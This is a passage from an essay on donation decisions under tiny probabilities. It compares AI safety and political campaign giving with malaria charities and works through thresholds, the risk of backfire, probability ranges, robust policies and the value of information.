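The value of the health charity also depends on how AI develops. A child saved today might die in an AI catastrophe a few years later, or might have survived anyway because advanced AI had ended malaria. In one cost-effectiveness model, accounting for both possibilities leaves a health donation with 74% of its value, which raises the cost of saving a life from $4,000 to about $5,400. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty about the AI work.

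For AI research, that uncertainty can be enormous. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* gives a low case in which the field has a 1% chance of reducing extinction risk by 1%, and a median case in which it has a 50% chance of reducing it by 5%. The two cases also differ in their assumptions about timing and the number of researchers. Each researcher's work is worth about 830 years of life in the low case and 5 million in the median case. Over the 20 years of work assumed in the low case, 830 years of life comes to about 40 for each year worked. Saving one young child's life through a malaria programme, at a cost of $4,000, would usually gain more than that.

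### One programme, many donations

A person who ignores small chances has to decide whose chance to measure. Suppose their threshold is 1 in a million and each dollar spent on the crisis network has the same effect.

| Money given | Chance on the experts' figures | Chance on the superforecasters' figures |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 1 in 800 | 1 in 8,300 |
| $500,000 | 1 in 800,000 | 1 in 8.3 million |
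| $5,000 | 1 in 80 million | 1 in 830 million |

Under the threshold, a billionaire can pay for the whole programme, but 100,000 people with $5,000 each must ignore any chance that their money will help, even though together they would pay for the same programme. The smallest gift that passes is $400,000 on the experts' figures and about $4.2 million on the superforecasters'. Nothing about the crisis network explains why, on the experts' figures, a gift of $410,000 should be worth making when one of $390,000 is worthless.

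Lewis noticed this problem and suggested counting a chance if it is above 1 in a million under at least one reasonable way of grouping the actions. The small donors could then judge the programme as a whole. A commenter on Thornley's essay similarly argued that if many small actions together reduce risk substantially, it makes no sense to reject every one of them for being small.

Grouping people's actions together doesn't help if the chance of success would stay tiny however many people joined in. The mugger could claim to be asking a million people for their wallets, but giving him a million wallets wouldn't make him any more likely to be telling the truth. A million donations to a well-run campaign, however, can pay for staff and advertising that one donation can't. So the donor can ask whether the chance of success would rise if many more people did the same thing.

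Tarsney's threshold avoids the problem because it rises in proportion to the number of lives the money could save elsewhere, so splitting the money into smaller gifts makes no difference. If the spread of the background uncertainty is a billion lives, the threshold is roughly 1 in a billion for $5,000 that could save about one life, and 1 in 10,000 for $500 million that could save 100,000 lives. The crisis network passes at both sizes on either group's figures if the potential benefit is large enough, though only narrowly on the superforecasters' figures.

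### When the effect could be harmful

The table of real efforts lists chances of making a difference for the better. A donor also has to subtract the chance of making things worse. If a gift has a 3 in a million chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 2.9 in a million chance of causing one, then:

> 3 − 2.9 = 0.1 in a million, or 1 in 10 million

With 8 billion lives at stake, a gift with a 3 in a million chance of helping and no chance of harm would save 24,000 lives in expectation. Subtracting a 2.9 in a million chance of harm reduces that to 800. If the chance of harm is really 3.1 in a million, the gift loses 800 lives in expectation instead. A 7% error in the chance of harm therefore turns a good gift into an equally bad one, and nobody can estimate either chance that precisely.

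Small-probability discounting gives inconsistent results here because both chances are above a threshold of 1 in a million, but their difference is below it. A donor who applies the threshold to the difference will ignore the gift, while one who applies it to each chance separately will count both in full and get 800 expected lives. Both methods can be defended, but for most donors, checking whether 2.9 is the right number would be more useful than choosing between them.

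People in the field think harm is a real possibility. A commenter on Thornley's essay observed that most of them believe some respected projects are increasing the risk, but disagree about which ones. Some safety research may have sped up the development of AI systems by making them easier to sell. In a cost-effectiveness model from the research group Rethink Priorities, a small AI safety project has by default a 96.4% chance of having no effect, and any effect has a 70% chance of being good. Out of 10,000 such projects, 252 would help and 108 would do harm. If the good and bad effects are equally large, the harm cancels 43% of the benefit.

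Political spending can easily backfire. Super PACs spent $27 million on the Bores race, according to Our Town Downtown's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Dem Nomination in Crowded Race*. Jewish Insider reports that spending by AI-linked groups helped raise Bores's profile as a leading advocate of regulation. Some of those groups were trying to defeat him, so part of their money may have helped the cause they opposed. He still lost, and we can't tell from the result how many votes the attacks won him.

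Donors who support regulation face the same risk. Neyman deducted 10% for the possibility that a well-funded Bores would attract more opposition spending. *Epistemic spot check*, a post that re-examines his model, calls that deduction too low but offers no evidence for a better number. If each extra dollar for Bores had led opponents to spend another, equally effective dollar, the correct deduction would have been 100%.

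With this much uncertainty about whether the campaign would help or harm, the donor would learn more by asking its opponents how it might backfire than by reading another estimate of how many people could live in the future.

### Deciding without a single probability

Some donors will conclude that they can't honestly give one number for their chance of making a difference. They could use a range instead. Suppose a donor can say only that the $500,000 gift lowers the probability of catastrophe by between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10,000. With 8 billion lives at stake, the gift would save between 80 and 800,000 lives in expectation, compared with 100 for the health charity.

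The donor then needs a rule for choosing with a range. If they choose an option only when it is better across the whole range, they can choose neither the campaign nor the charity. If they judge each option by its worst case, they choose the charity, which saves 100 lives to the campaign's 80, and the possibility of saving 800,000 has no effect on the decision. If they pick a number from the middle, they are back to using a single probability. A range describes what the donor knows more accurately, but it leaves them either undecided or with a choice that depends on exactly where the range ends.

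Ranges work well when every value in them leads to the same choice. *Epistemic spot check* replaced most of Neyman's single figures with ranges and found a 50% chance that it cost between $36,000 and $380,000 to raise Bores's probability of winning by one percentage point. If his victory would have reduced the chance of everyone dying by 1 in 5,000, as Neyman estimated, a $7,000 gift would have saved between about 300 and 3,100 lives in expectation. The same money would save one or two lives through GiveWell's charities.

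A donor who accepted the 1 in 5,000 figure could therefore have chosen between the two without knowing where the cost fell in that range. At the high end of the range, the choice would reverse only if the benefit of electing Bores were about 150 times smaller than Neyman thought, or negative. According to the post, its model estimates only the cost of changing an election, and the effect on extinction risk is much harder to estimate.

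Another option is to support policies that do fairly well whatever the level of risk. This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend for governments. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an incident-reporting law saves 200 lives by preventing ordinary accidents and removes 1% of the risk of extinction. A strict licensing law removes 20% of that risk but causes a million deaths by delaying new medicines.

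| Risk of extinction | Expected lives saved by the reporting law | Expected lives saved by the licensing law |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 million | 159 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8,200 | −840,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 208 | −1 million |

The reporting law is worth having at every level of risk in the table, so politicians can support it without agreeing on the risk. But it may do far too little if the risk is high. At a risk of 10%, choosing it over the licensing law gives up 151 million expected lives. The choice also still depends partly on probabilities, because someone has to decide which levels of risk are plausible enough to include in the table.

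The donor could instead pay for information before deciding. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the $500,000 gift is worth 300 lives and a 75% chance that it is worth nothing. Its expected value is 75 lives, so the health charity, which saves 100, is the better choice. Now suppose that a $50,000 study would reveal which case is true. The donor would have $450,000 left, enough to save 270 lives through a campaign that works or 90 through the charity:

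> 25% × 270 + 75% × 90 = 135 lives

The study is worth buying even though it uses a tenth of the money, but it wouldn't be if the donor were going to choose the charity regardless of the findings.

This is a reason to choose research questions carefully. *Epistemic spot check* identifies the cost of winning a vote as by far the most important uncertainty in Neyman's model of the election, and suggests that another five to ten hours of work could produce a more confident estimate. That might help someone choosing between Bores and another candidate, since Neyman thought donating to Bores was only two or three times as good as the next-best political donation. But it would do little for someone choosing between Bores and mosquito nets, who mainly needs to know what Bores would achieve in Congress.

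Waiting for information can also make a donation less effective. In *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, written in 2026, Neyman considered a very close result more likely than he had in October. Anyone who waited for that news before donating would have been better informed, but by Neyman's earlier estimate, each dollar would have achieved only 40% as much as one given on launch day. If the donor's campaign lost the same share of its effectiveness during the study, the 270 lives would fall to 108, and the expected total from 135 to 94.5. The donor would then do better to give the full $500,000 to the health charity immediately.
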